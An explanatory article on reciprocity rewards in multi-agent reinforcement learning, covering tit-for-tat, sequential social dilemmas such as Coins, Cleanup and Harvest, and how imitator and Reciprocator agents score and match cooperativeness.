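# Intrinsic Reciprocity Rewards in Deep Reinforcement Learning

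## Social dilemmas, tit-for-tat and the idea of rewarding reciprocity

A reciprocity reward is an extra term in a learning agent's reward that is larger when the agent treats others as well, or as badly, as they have treated it. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several programs learn by trial and error in a shared world, use such terms to get agents to cooperate in social dilemmas, where each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. A shared fishery is a standard example. The idea of reciprocity is much older than these programs, and most of the early theory comes from one small game.

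### The Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will choose. Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, uses these payoffs, in dollars, with the row player's first:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

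A player scores higher by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Game theorists label the four payoffs T (temptation, here 5), R (reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) defines a social dilemma as a game where R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and where players have at least one of two motives to defect, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The Prisoner's Dilemma has both motives. The condition 2R > T + S means that players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

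Repeating the game changes the problem only if the players don't know when it will end, because each player then has to weigh an immediate gain against the partner's later response. If they know which round is last, both will defect in it, so they have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning leads them to defect in every earlier round.

Axelrod wanted to know how to play this repeated game well, so in 1979 he invited game theorists to submit programs to a tournament. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) report that the 14 entries and a program that chose at random played each other and copies of themselves for 200 rounds per pairing. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came first. It cooperates on the first move, then copies its partner's previous move. It averaged 504 points per pairing, while two programs that always cooperated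 with each other would get 600 each. Tit-for-tat also won a second tournament, which had 63 programs and games of unpredictable length.

Axelrod credited the success to four properties:

- Nice: it is never the first to defect.
- Provocable: it answers a defection with a defection.
- Forgiving: it goes back to cooperating once the partner does.
- Clear: the partner can recognise the pattern and adapt to it.

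Axelrod had expected a good player to be slow to retaliate, but he changed his mind after seeing the results of his tournaments. If a player waits too long to answer a defection, its partner learns that it can gain by defecting.

Tit-for-tat can make cooperation worthwhile for a purely selfish partner. Suppose that after every round there is a 90% chance of another. Against tit-for-tat, a partner who always cooperates gets 3 points per round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. One who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 14. Alternating between defection and cooperation gives about 26. With these payoffs, always cooperating is a best response to tit-for-tat as long as the chance of another round is at least two in three.

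The tournaments' support for tit-for-tat itself is less certain. Rapoport and his co-authors used the first tournament's scores to replay it as a two-stage contest, with three groups of five and a final among the group winners, for all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. Tit-for-tat won 11.0% of these contests, while two other entries won 30.0% and 24.8%. Tit-for-tat also cannot outscore its partner in any single pairing, so it comes last when entries are ranked by pairings won. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* adds that Axelrod shared preliminary results with participants, which may have influenced what they submitted. The reanalysis supports niceness more strongly than it supports tit-for-tat, since the eight nice programs won 99.7% of the replayed contests, but it reuses the same 15 programs and so provides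 little evidence about other fields of entrants. There is also a case for being more forgiving than tit-for-tat, as *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart, 2013) found that generous strategies, which forgive defecting opponents, dominate in all but the smallest evolving populations.

The four properties have remained influential longer than the claim that tit-for-tat is the best strategy. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes et al., 2019) used them as design principles for learning agents.

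### Reinforcement learning in brief

A reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its world, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. It repeats this many thousands of times and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy.

The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its future rewards with later ones counting for less:

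r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Like the chance of another round discussed above, discounting determines how much a partner's future response can matter.

Three further quantities come up constantly:

- The value function V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy.
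- The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on.
- The advantage is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

If V is 10 and picking up a coin has a Q of 12, the advantage of picking it up is 2, which is how much better that action is than what the policy does on average in that state. Many learning algorithms make actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely. In practice the agent has to estimate the advantage, for instance by adding the reward it received to the discounted value of the next state and subtracting the value of the state it left.

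In a game with several agents, V and Q depend on every agent's policy, so they change as the others learn. One can also use them to measure how much agent A's action raises or lowers agent B's expected return, and reciprocity rewards rely heavily on this measure.

The environment reward comes from the game itself. Any reward the designer adds during training, including a reciprocity reward, is an intrinsic reward.

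### Why tit-for-tat does not carry over

Copying the partner's last move works when the only moves are "cooperate" and "defect". When agents move around a grid, whether an agent is cooperating depends on its whole course of action, so copying a single move, such as a step to the left, does not reciprocate the partner's cooperation or defection.

Leibo and his co-authors call such games sequential social dilemmas and list features of real dilemmas that the payoff table leaves out. Real dilemmas extend over time. The labels "cooperate" and "defect" apply to policies, which can be more or less cooperative. Players act only roughly at the same time, so one can see what the other has begun to do and respond. Each has only partial information about the world and about the others.

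Policies can be cooperative to different degrees, which makes them hard to sort into two categories. In Gathering, one of Leibo's games, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the rival for a while. Firing earns no direct reward, so a player's rate of firing is a reasonable measure of aggression. To label policies, the researchers have to choose a firing rate below which a policy counts as cooperative and a higher rate above which it counts as defecting, and policies in between get neither label.

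One way around this is to build the two categories by hand. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, train a fully cooperative policy and a selfish policy in advance. Their agent switches to the selfish policy for a time when its partner has gained too much by deviating from cooperation. This works very well in a simple two-player game, but Eccles and colleagues give three reasons why it may work less well elsewhere. The agent may not have an accurate model of the environment to simulate the consequences of a partner's action. With many players, there may be no single cooperative policy to compare against, since a good group might have some members working while others eat. Finally, the agent should respond to a somewhat selfish partner by being somewhat selfish itself, which is hard to do by switching between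 two extremes.

### Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

Much of the research on reciprocity rewards uses three gridworld games.

Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced Coins, a two-player game on a 5 × 5 board. Coins appear in two colours, one for each player. A player gets 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Games last around 500 steps. The pair does best when each player takes only its own colour. When both take whichever coin is nearest, about half the coins they pick up are the other player's colour, so each coin adds 1 to the collector's reward and subtracts 1 from the other player's on average, for a joint gain of zero. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) gives the loss as 1 in the text but 2 in its illustration of the game. Only 2 is consistent with the paper's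 remark that indiscriminate collecting yields no net reward.

Cleanup and Harvest are larger games. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives the fullest description of their rules. Five agents play for 1,000 steps, each seeing only the 15 × 15 squares around it, and each apple gives a reward of 1. Agents can also fine each other with a beam that takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's.

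In Cleanup the apples grow in a field, and a river some distance away determines how fast. At every step there is a 50% chance that new waste appears in the river, up to the point where waste covers 40% of it. The more waste, the slower the apples grow, and at 40% none grow at all. Each episode starts with the river in that condition. An agent can go and clean, but cleaning earns nothing, and the apples it makes possible go to whoever is standing in the field. This is a public goods dilemma, in which somebody has to pay for what everyone shares. (The growth formula that Hughes and colleagues print has apples growing faster as waste builds up. It contradicts their description and is presumably a slip.)

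Harvest is a commons dilemma. An empty spot regrows an apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it: 0.5% per step with one, 2% with two, and 5% with three or more. With none, the probability is zero, so a patch that agents have stripped bare stays bare for the rest of the episode. Agents cooperate by leaving apples unpicked, especially the last ones in a sparse patch.

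### Why naive learners end up defecting

A naive learner maximises its own environment reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Two naive learners playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma nearly always end in mutual defection, even though they can represent tit-for-tat and would both gain from playing it.

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested whether agents would learn to cooperate under favorable conditions. The agents could see what both players had done in the previous round, which is enough memory for tit-for-tat, and every game began as if both had just cooperated. Games lasted 20 rounds on average. Cooperation emerged reliably only when the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperating was the better move whatever the partner did, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, two naive learners averaged −1.98 in a version of the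 game where pairs that learned to cooperate scored close to −1.

Early in training, the partner acts more or less at random, and its behaviour does not depend on how the learner has treated it. Defection against such a partner has a positive advantage in every round, so both learners drift towards defecting. Once both defect, an agent that cooperates alone loses points. An agent could learn to cooperate only with a partner that already retaliates and forgives, and the environment reward gives the partner little incentive to start doing so. Evolution can escape mutual defection in a way that paired learners cannot, because a few tit-for-tat mutants in a population of defectors lose one round to each defector but gain a long run of cooperation whenever they meet one another.

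Delayed consequences make the dilemma harder in the larger games. In Harvest, Eccles and colleagues found that selfish groups did well early in training, when the agents were still bad at picking apples, and earned less as they improved. The trained selfish agents picked their apples, on average, a tenth of the way through the episode, whereas an evenly spread harvest would average halfway. An agent is rewarded for an apple immediately, but the damage comes later and falls on all five agents, so it is hard for the learning algorithm to link the two.

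Some social dilemmas are mild enough for naive, selfish learners to get along. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues found that agents trained where apples were plentiful used the beam much less than agents trained where apples were scarce.

### Unconditional and conditional rewards

The obvious remedy is to reward agents for each other's welfare. Lerer and Peysakhovich did this in Coins by giving both players the sum of the two rewards during training. These agents learned to leave each other's coins alone and scored 68 each, compared with 2 each for pairs trained only on their own rewards.

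When paired with a selfish agent, the same cooperators scored −56 and their partner scored 109. Their combined score was 53, compared with 136 for two cooperators. The selfish agent has no reason to change, since learning to cooperate would lower its score from 109 to 68. When the researchers held a cooperative agent fixed and trained a new selfish agent beside it, the new agent learned to exploit it.

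Eccles and colleagues also object that collective reward rewards an agent for other agents' work, which makes it hard for the agent to learn which of its own actions helped and can leave it idle. They add that collective reward requires access to everyone's reward, which an agent outside a simulation will often not have.

The most important objection here is that a summed reward leaves an agent open to exploitation, because the reward doesn't depend on how the partner has treated the agent. Taking the partner's coin adds 1 and subtracts 2, whether the partner has been considerate or has been stealing all game. Zhou and colleagues argue more generally that agents with purely prosocial rewards cannot regulate partners who don't share those rewards.

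A reciprocity reward depends on how the partner has behaved. The same theft can now lower the agent's total reward if the partner has behaved well and raise it if the partner has behaved badly. An agent that learns from this reward should come to act something like tit-for-tat, which changes how much its partner gains from selfishness. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a 90% chance of another round, constant defection is worth 50 points against an unconditional cooperator, compared with 30 for cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, as above, constant defection is worth 14. With enough experience, the partner can notice this difference without any extra reward of its own.

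Designs differ in what they reward. Eccles and colleagues penalise their "imitators" for being more or less cooperative than a selfish learner in the same game, while the "Reciprocators" of Zhou and colleagues receive a bonus for responding to help with help and to harm with harm. The inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues are a borderline case, because their penalty depends on how unequal the players' rewards are, regardless of which actions caused the inequality. Rewarding reciprocity itself requires a numerical measure of how well a co-player has behaved. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each move provides this measure directly, but in Cleanup or Harvest the designer has to write a formula for it or have the agent learn one.

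## How an agent scores the cooperativeness of a player

A cooperativeness score is a number an agent computes to measure how much a player's recent behaviour helped or harmed others. A reciprocating agent needs a score for its partner, to decide how much help or harm to return, and usually one for itself, to check whether it has returned that much. Inequity aversion compares players' rewards. The other designs either count particular acts or estimate how much each action changed someone's future reward.

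### Counting acts by hand

Eccles and colleagues wrote a metric for each of their three games. Their imitators use it to score both themselves and the innovator, the selfish learner whose cooperativeness they have to match. Each metric gives points for certain acts and adds them up, with older acts counting for less:

N = nₜ + 0.95 nₜ₋₁ + 0.95² nₜ₋₂ + …

Here nₜ is the number of points for the latest act, and N is what Eccles and colleagues call the player's niceness. The games differ in what earns points:

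| Game | Act | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Taking a coin of the other player's colour | −1 |
| Cleanup | Removing waste from the river | +1 |
| Harvest | Eating an apple | Number of other apples within two squares, up to 3 |

The best possible score in Coins is zero. A player who collects only coins of its own colour scores zero, and so does a player who stands still, which is reasonable because neither harms the partner. With a decay factor of 0.95 per step, a theft loses half its weight after about 14 steps and nine tenths after 45. About 50 coins appear in a 500-step game, so two players who always take the nearest coin would each steal about once every 40 steps. By the time a player steals again, its previous theft has fallen to 13% of its original weight.

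In Cleanup, a player who removed waste on every step would approach a score of 20. The score counts only waste removal, although players can also affect each other through fines, so a player who cleaned diligently while fining everyone nearby would still score high. Each piece removed also earns the same point whether the river is nearly clean or so dirty that removing one piece makes no difference to the apples.

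Harvest was harder to score, and Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that it has no clear metric of cooperation. The cap of 3 fits the rule for regrowth, since an empty spot regrows its apple no faster with four neighbours than with three. But eating an apple never earns negative points, even when it is the last one in a patch that can then never recover. It only reduces the points from earlier apples. A player who has long eaten apples with three neighbours has a score near 60, and eating an isolated apple lowers it to about 57.

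The Harvest sum also runs over apples eaten, not time steps, so a player who has eaten nothing scores zero. A player who has eaten only isolated apples gets the same score, even though it has destroyed several patches while the player who ate nothing has left them all intact. This probably matters little once all the players are eating steadily.

Eccles and colleagues used the metrics partly as a scientific control. If a metric is accurate, the experimenter can study how players respond to reciprocity without also checking whether the imitator has learned what cooperation is. But someone has to understand each new game well enough to write a metric for it.

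### The niceness network

The niceness network replaces the formula with a learned estimate of how much the innovator's action changes the imitator's future return. It makes two predictions:

- V(s) is the return the imitator can expect when the innovator is in state s.
- Q(s, a) is the return the imitator can expect when the innovator is in state s and takes action a.

The niceness of the action is the difference:

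n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's niceness is the advantage from ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the state and action belong to one player and the return to another. The imitator adds up the niceness of successive actions with the same 0.95 decay as in the hand-coded metrics. *The Imitation Game* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) points out that the method does not require access to other players' rewards, because the imitator trains the network on its own reward.

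The imitator trains the network with temporal-difference learning, TD(λ). It compares each prediction with a combination of the rewards it later received and the network's predictions for later states, then adjusts the network to reduce the difference. A higher λ gives more weight to rewards received over many steps and less to the network's own next prediction. Eccles and colleagues set λ to 0.9 in Coins and 0.95 in the larger games.

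The network's discount factor is 0.9 in Coins and 0.99 in Cleanup and Harvest, which are larger games where effects on other players are delayed. A reward 20 steps away therefore keeps 12% of its weight in Coins and 82% in the other two games.

Suppose the innovator is standing next to one of the imitator's coins, and it takes the coin 80% of the time in such situations. Taking it gives the imitator a reward of −2. If we ignore later rewards, V is −1.6, Q for taking the coin is −2 and Q for leaving it is 0. Taking the coin therefore has a niceness of −0.4, and leaving it has +1.6.

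Eccles and colleagues checked the network in Coins. They took the final policies from one training run, played 100 episodes and averaged the network's predictions for three kinds of action by the innovator:

| Innovator's action | Average niceness |
|---|---|
| Takes the imitator's coin | −0.35 ± 0.02 |
| Takes its own coin | −0.004 ± 0.004 |
| Takes no coin | 0.007 ± 0.001 |

The network had learned to distinguish the one directly harmful act from the harmless ones. The score of −0.35 is small compared with the 2 points that the imitator loses. The example above suggests that this is because V already includes most of the coming loss when the innovator is beside the coin. Some of the negative score goes to earlier moves instead. In one episode, the network gave its lowest values to moves that brought the innovator closer to the imitator's coin.

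This is good evidence that the method can work, but it comes from one run in the simplest of the three games. Eccles and colleagues report no similar check for Cleanup or Harvest, where harm is delayed and harder to trace to an action. The check also covers only the innovator's actions. An imitator has to score its own actions too, but the network never trains on those.

### Using the innovator's network to score the imitator

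The imitator scores itself by giving the network its own state and action as if they were the innovator's. The network then estimates how much the imitator's action helped the innovator, without using the innovator's rewards. This works only if the two players are interchangeable, meaning they have the same states, actions and payoffs, and receive the same observation in the same situation.

Even Coins fails this test at first, because one player does harm by taking red coins and the other by taking blue ones. Eccles and colleagues fixed this by swapping the colours in the innovator's observations, so that the same colour always represents the player's own coins in the network's input. They did not change the rules of the game.

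There is no such easy fix when players have different roles. If only one player could clean the river and only the other could reach the apples, the network could learn what cleaning does for the apple picker, but it could not learn from this what the picker can do in return. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not apply to asymmetric games, and suggest that indirect reciprocity, where others repay a player's help to one partner, may suit those games better.

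A second difficulty is that interchangeable players can still behave differently. The network learns from the innovator's actions, so it has little data on actions that the innovator rarely takes. If a selfish innovator almost never cleans the river, Q for cleaning is little better than a guess, and an imitator that does clean may get a high or low score because of estimation error. The risk is greatest while the innovator is still selfish, which is also when the imitator most needs a reliable estimate of the value of cooperation.

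More data on single actions would not remove the problem entirely. Q estimates what happens if the player takes an action and then carries on as the innovator would. A step towards the river is valuable only if the player goes on to clean, but the network gives the step the same score either way, based on what the innovator usually does next.

Eccles and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a training term that keeps the imitator's policy close to the innovator's. They also found that the niceness score often produced cooperation without this term. Their explanation is that some actions help or harm others under almost any policy, just as driving without a catalytic converter harms society wherever and whenever someone does it.

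### Value influence and the counterfactual baseline

Zhou and colleagues also measure how much one player's action changes another's expected return, but they take both players' actions into account. The value influence of player i on player j is:

VI = Qⱼ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Qⱼ(s, a′, aⱼ)

Qⱼ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) is j's expected return when the two players take actions aᵢ and aⱼ in state s. The second term, the counterfactual baseline, is the average of Qⱼ over every action a′ that i could have taken, weighted by the action's probability under i's policy, with j's action held fixed. The difference is how much i's action raises or lowers j's expected return compared with what i does on average.

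Suppose i cooperates half the time in one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. If j cooperates, j gets 3 or 0 depending on i's move, an average of 1.5, so the value influence of i's move is +1.5 for cooperating and −1.5 for defecting. If j defects, j gets 5 or 1, an average of 3, so the value influence is +2 for cooperating and −2 for defecting. The niceness network does not take the imitator's own move as an input, so it would average over these two cases.

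Value influence has an immediate and a future part:

VI = (rⱼ − r̄ⱼ) + γ Σ [p(s′) − p̄(s′)] Vⱼ(s′)

The bars mark averages over the actions i could have taken. The first part is the change in j's reward on this step. The second is the change in the probability of each next state s′, multiplied by what that state is worth to j. In Coins, Zhou and colleagues' agents predict the reward and the state probabilities separately. (The paper prints 1 − p̄/p where this formula has p − p̄. The two agree only if each next state is also weighted by p.)

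An agent would need to know its partner's policy to calculate the baseline exactly. The Reciprocator instead trains a predictor of the return that does not receive the partner's action as input, so the predictor's best estimate is an average over the actions the partner tends to take.

The training data include several earlier rounds of play, about 262,000 steps in Coins. Zhou and colleagues keep the older data because, if the baseline immediately followed the partner's latest policy, the partner could change its behaviour to manipulate the standard it is judged by.

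The Reciprocator also scores its own influence on the partner by estimating the partner's return from the partner's rewards, which Zhou and colleagues assume it can observe. This is a stronger assumption than Eccles and colleagues make, but it lets the agent estimate influence separately in each direction, so the players don't need to be interchangeable. Zhou and colleagues tested only symmetric games, so it is unclear whether this works well in asymmetric ones.

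### Why a steady cooperator scores zero

Both learned scores average to zero over the actions that the scored player's own policy would choose, which limits what they can measure.

For the niceness network, V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the innovator's possible actions, weighted by the innovator's policy π:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a)

The average niceness of the innovator's actions in state s is therefore:

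Σ π(a|s) [Q(s, a) − V(s)] = V(s) − V(s) = 0

Value influence also averages zero in every state, because its baseline is defined as the average of the term it is subtracted from. A discounted sum over many steps therefore averages zero too. In practice, these averages are only approximately zero because the networks make errors.

The scores thus register departures from a player's habits and say nothing about how cooperative those habits are. The next table gives i's value influence in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma when j cooperates:

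| How often i cooperates | Score for cooperating | Score for defecting | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 90% of the time | +0.3 | −2.7 | 0 |
| Always | 0 | −3 | 0 |

A partner who always cooperates or always defects scores zero on every move, so a Reciprocator adds nothing new to its influence balance, the running total of influence it has yet to repay. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Zhou and colleagues saw that once a naive learner had settled into predictable cooperation, its measured influence fell towards zero and the Reciprocator began to exploit it. The hand-coded metrics don't have this weakness, since a player who keeps cleaning the river keeps a high score.

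The baseline preserves the difference between actions, since cooperating scores 3 more than defecting in every row of the table, whatever the partner's habits. But a lasting change in behaviour affects the score only temporarily. If a steady cooperator turns to constant defection, its score is −3 per round at first, then returns to zero as the predictor learns the new habit. Zhou and colleagues train the predictor on older data, which delays this adjustment but doesn't prevent it.

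The fact that scores average to zero can also explain why steps on which the innovator took no coin had a small positive score in Eccles and colleagues' check. If the innovator took a wrong coin on about one step in fifty and scored −0.35 each time, its other steps would have to average about +0.007 to balance the total.

For an imitator, however, the niceness network scores both players against the innovator's usual choices. The innovator's score therefore averages zero. The imitator's average score measures how much more or less its choices help the other player than the innovator's usual choices would in the same states. Suppose the innovator always defects and the imitator always cooperates. With a perfect network and the payoffs above, the innovator would score 0 and the imitator +3 per round while the other player cooperates. If both always cooperate, both score 0.

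An imitator can therefore detect a lasting difference between itself and the innovator, even though it cannot tell from either score how cooperative the pair is. A Reciprocator cannot detect this difference in the same way, because it measures each player's influence against that player's own habits. If one player always cooperates and the other always defects, both score zero.

### How long past behaviour counts

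With a decay of 0.95, Eccles and colleagues' imitators have a memory of roughly 20 steps, which is short compared with episodes of 500 or 1,000 steps. A slower decay would make an imitator respond to bad behaviour for longer and forgive it later. The Reciprocator's influence balance has no decay, so harm stays in the total at full weight until influence in the other direction cancels it.

A third option is a fixed window, after which past behaviour stops counting altogether. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, use one in their collection of 20 test games, which they based on business relationships where firms cooperate and compete at the same time. An action in these games is a number, the amount that an agent contributes, so scoring it requires no learned estimate of its effects. In the games about reciprocity, the score is the partner's current contribution minus its average over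 the previous five steps:

s(t) = a(t) − [a(t−1) + … + a(t−5)] / 5

A steady contributor scores zero here too, and a new level of contribution becomes the standard after only five steps. If a partner raises its contribution from 50 to 60 and keeps it there, its successive scores are 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. In *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, Pant and Yu (2026) regard this as an advantage because the standard adapts when everyone's behaviour shifts and a rise in cooperation cannot reinforce itself indefinitely.

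After a single lapse, the window gives a partner credit for returning to normal. Suppose a partner normally contributes 1, contributes 0 once and then returns to 1. It scores −1 for the lapse, which lowers its five-step average to 0.8, so it scores +0.2 on each of the next five steps for its normal contribution. Pant and Yu pass scores through the function tanh, which compresses large values more than small ones. The −1 becomes −0.76 and the five later scores total +0.99, so the partner gets more credit for returning to normal than blame for the lapse. Their model then multiplies each response by the agent's trust in the partner. Trust falls after a defection, which offsets some of the credit.

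Whether the signal reaches the learning agent depends on which Coopetition-Gym reward is used. The "private" reward is the agent's own payoff, and the "cooperative" reward is the average payoff of all agents. Neither includes the signal. The equations for the "integrated" reward add a reciprocity term that contains the signal. But elsewhere Pant and Yu describe this reward as a weighted sum of payoffs without that term, and the documentation for Coopetition-Gym's *ReciprocalDilemma-v0* describes multiplying the payoff by a reciprocity factor instead. The signal appears to enter the integrated reward, but exactly how is unclear.

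If the term is added, as in the equations, it also gives the agent a weak incentive to reciprocate. Its size depends on what the partner has just done, whatever the agent does on that step, so the agent gains when its partner is unusually generous but gets nothing extra for returning the favour. The agent benefits from reciprocating only if this makes the partner more generous later.

### What the agent has to observe

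The scores place different demands on the agent and its designer:

| Score | Partner's states | Partner's actions | Rewards | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded metrics | Only details that identify the relevant acts, such as a coin's colour | Only the relevant acts | None | A formula for each game |
| Niceness network | Yes | Yes | The imitator's own | Interchangeable players |
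| Value influence | Yes, as part of the full game state | Yes | The agent's own and its partner's | Data from past play to estimate the baseline |
| Five-step signal | No | Yes | None | Actions that are themselves amounts of cooperation |

An agent needs its partner's rewards only to compute the value influence of its own actions. It could score its partner using only its own rewards, but then it couldn't estimate how much it had helped or harmed the partner in return.

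The niceness network also needs the innovator's states and actions. In Cleanup and Harvest, each player sees only the area around it, so the imitator often cannot see what the innovator sees, and the training system has to supply this information. Eccles and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption, citing evidence that the human brain automatically infers other people's states and actions, but their imitators do not make such inferences.

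## The matching reward given to imitators

Once an imitator has a score for itself and one for the innovator, it needs a reason to bring the two into line. Eccles and colleagues provide one by penalising it for any difference between them. The innovator still learns from the environment reward alone, so it becomes more cooperative only if the imitators' reactions make cooperation pay. (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, leave the reward alone and change how the agent values its actions instead.)

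### From two scores to one reward

Innovators and imitators train side by side, with the same network design and the same advantage-based learning algorithm, A3C. On each step, the imitator's reward comes about as follows:

1. The game pays the imitator its environment reward, such as 1 for an apple.
2. The imitator updates its own score, Nᵢₘ, and the innovator's score, Nᵢₙᵥ.
3. It squares the difference between them and puts a minus sign in front.
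4. It scales the result and adds it to the environment reward.

Before scaling, the matching reward is:

m = −(Nᵢₘ − Nᵢₙᵥ)²

If the innovator's score is 6, an imitator gets a reward of −4 whether its score is 4 or 8, so the penalty is the same for being too kind as for being too harsh. Because the difference is squared, the penalty for a difference of 2 is four times the penalty for a difference of 1. This gives the imitator a strong incentive to correct large differences and little incentive to correct small ones.

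In the five-player games, one innovator plays with four imitators. Each imitator compares its score only with the innovator's, so a change in the innovator's behaviour gives all four a reason to change theirs.

### The scaling, and a sign that must be wrong

Eccles and colleagues print the imitator's full reward as:

r = r_env + c × m / μ(m)

Here r_env is the environment reward, μ(m) is the average of m over a batch of experience, and c is a weight tuned for each game.

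As written, this formula rewards the imitator for mismatches. Since m is never positive, its average is negative, and dividing a negative penalty by that average gives a positive reward. If a batch contains penalties of −1, −4 and −1, the average is −2 and the scaled values are +0.5, +2 and +0.5, so the step with the largest mismatch gets the largest reward.

The formula makes sense if μ is the average of the absolute values, which would turn the same penalties into −0.5, −2 and −0.5. Other versions of the paper by Eccles and colleagues don't settle the matter directly, since the PDF and HTML have the same formula and the conference abstract has none. The error is almost certainly in the printed formula, not the experiments, because the text describes the scaling in terms of "total absolute reward" and the trained imitators matched the innovator, which they would have been unlikely to do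 if mismatch had been rewarded.

The weights were:

| | Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching weight c, hand-coded metric | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.0 |
| Matching weight c, niceness network | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The paper calls c a proportion of the total reward, which cannot be right for a value of 3.0. If μ is an average of absolute values, c is the average size of the penalty per step. Two players who cooperate perfectly in Coins earn about 0.05 each per step, so an average penalty of 0.1 is twice the reward each gets from the game. In Harvest, an average penalty of 3.0 equals the reward from three apples on every step, so matching must have dominated the metric-matching imitators' reward. The two kinds of imitator are also hard to compare in Harvest, since they differ in the weight on matching as well as in how they score behaviour.

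Dividing by the batch average also keeps the penalty from shrinking as the imitator improves. The average penalty is always c, however closely the scores match, so a small difference brings a larger penalty once large differences have become rare.

As a rough calculation for Coins, suppose that the innovator's score is zero and a metric-matching imitator steals a coin, earning a reward of 1. The theft opens a difference of 1 between the scores, which then shrinks by 5% per step. Summed over later steps with the agents' discount factor of 0.99, the unscaled penalty is about 9.4. If each player has been stealing about once every 40 steps, independently of the other, the average squared difference is about 0.5. The scaled penalty for the theft is then 0.1 × 9.4 / 0.5, or about 1.9, which outweighs the reward for the coin. If each player has been stealing only once every 200 steps, the scaled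 penalty for the same theft is about 9.

The formula breaks down if the scores match perfectly throughout a batch, because it then divides by an average of zero. The paper does not explain how the program handles this, but adding a small constant to the denominator would be enough.

### Retaliation and forgiveness in Coins

Suppose for illustration that scores decay by a factor of 0.9 per step. The innovator took one of the imitator's coins two steps ago, so its score is −0.9² = −0.81. The imitator has stolen nothing and has a score of 0. If it steals a coin now, its score falls to −1. The unscaled penalties are:

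| Time since the innovator's theft | Innovator's score | Penalty if the imitator does not steal | Penalty if it steals now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −0.81 | 0.656 | 0.036 |
| 6 steps | −0.53 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 7 steps | −0.48 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 10 steps | −0.35 | 0.12 | 0.42 |

Retaliating incurs a much smaller penalty than doing nothing two steps after the theft, but a much larger one after ten steps. The two penalties are equal when the innovator's score reaches −0.5, midway between 0 and −1, which happens between six and seven steps after the theft.

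Comparing the penalties on a single step is enough. If neither player steals again, both scores shrink at the same rate, so the choice with the smaller penalty now also has the smaller penalty on every later step.

The experiments used a decay factor of 0.95, which makes the imitator slower to forgive. The tipping point falls between 13 and 14 steps after the offence. At ten steps, retaliating would still bring the smaller penalty, 0.16 compared with 0.36.

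More generally, stealing reduces the matching penalty whenever the imitator's score is more than 0.5 above the innovator's. An innovator that steals repeatedly keeps lowering its own score, so an imitator that follows this rule will steal at roughly the same rate. The reward therefore produces graded reciprocity without the separate policies for cooperating and defecting that Lerer and Peysakhovich's agents need.

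Stealing a coin earns the imitator an environment reward of 1 whether or not the innovator deserves it. After a recent theft, both the environment reward and the matching reward favour stealing. Once the tipping point has passed, only the environment reward does, so the imitator forgives only if the matching penalty is large enough. In the other two games, an imitator can similarly lower its score by leaving the river dirty or stripping a patch of apples, which a selfish agent would do anyway. The weight c therefore matters mainly for restraint, since the environment reward already favours retaliation.

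The imitator also needs an opportunity to retaliate. Coins of the innovator's colour appear about once every 20 steps in this version of the game, so there is a roughly even chance that no new one appears in the 13 steps after a theft. If none appears and none is already on the board, the theft goes unpunished.

### How the design meets Axelrod's conditions

The matching reward secures some of Axelrod's four properties better than others.

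The symmetric penalty makes an imitator provocable, because it also applies when the imitator is more cooperative than the innovator. If the penalty applied only when the imitator was less cooperative, the imitator would have no intrinsic reason to retaliate, and an innovator could exploit it much as selfish agents exploit unconditional cooperators.

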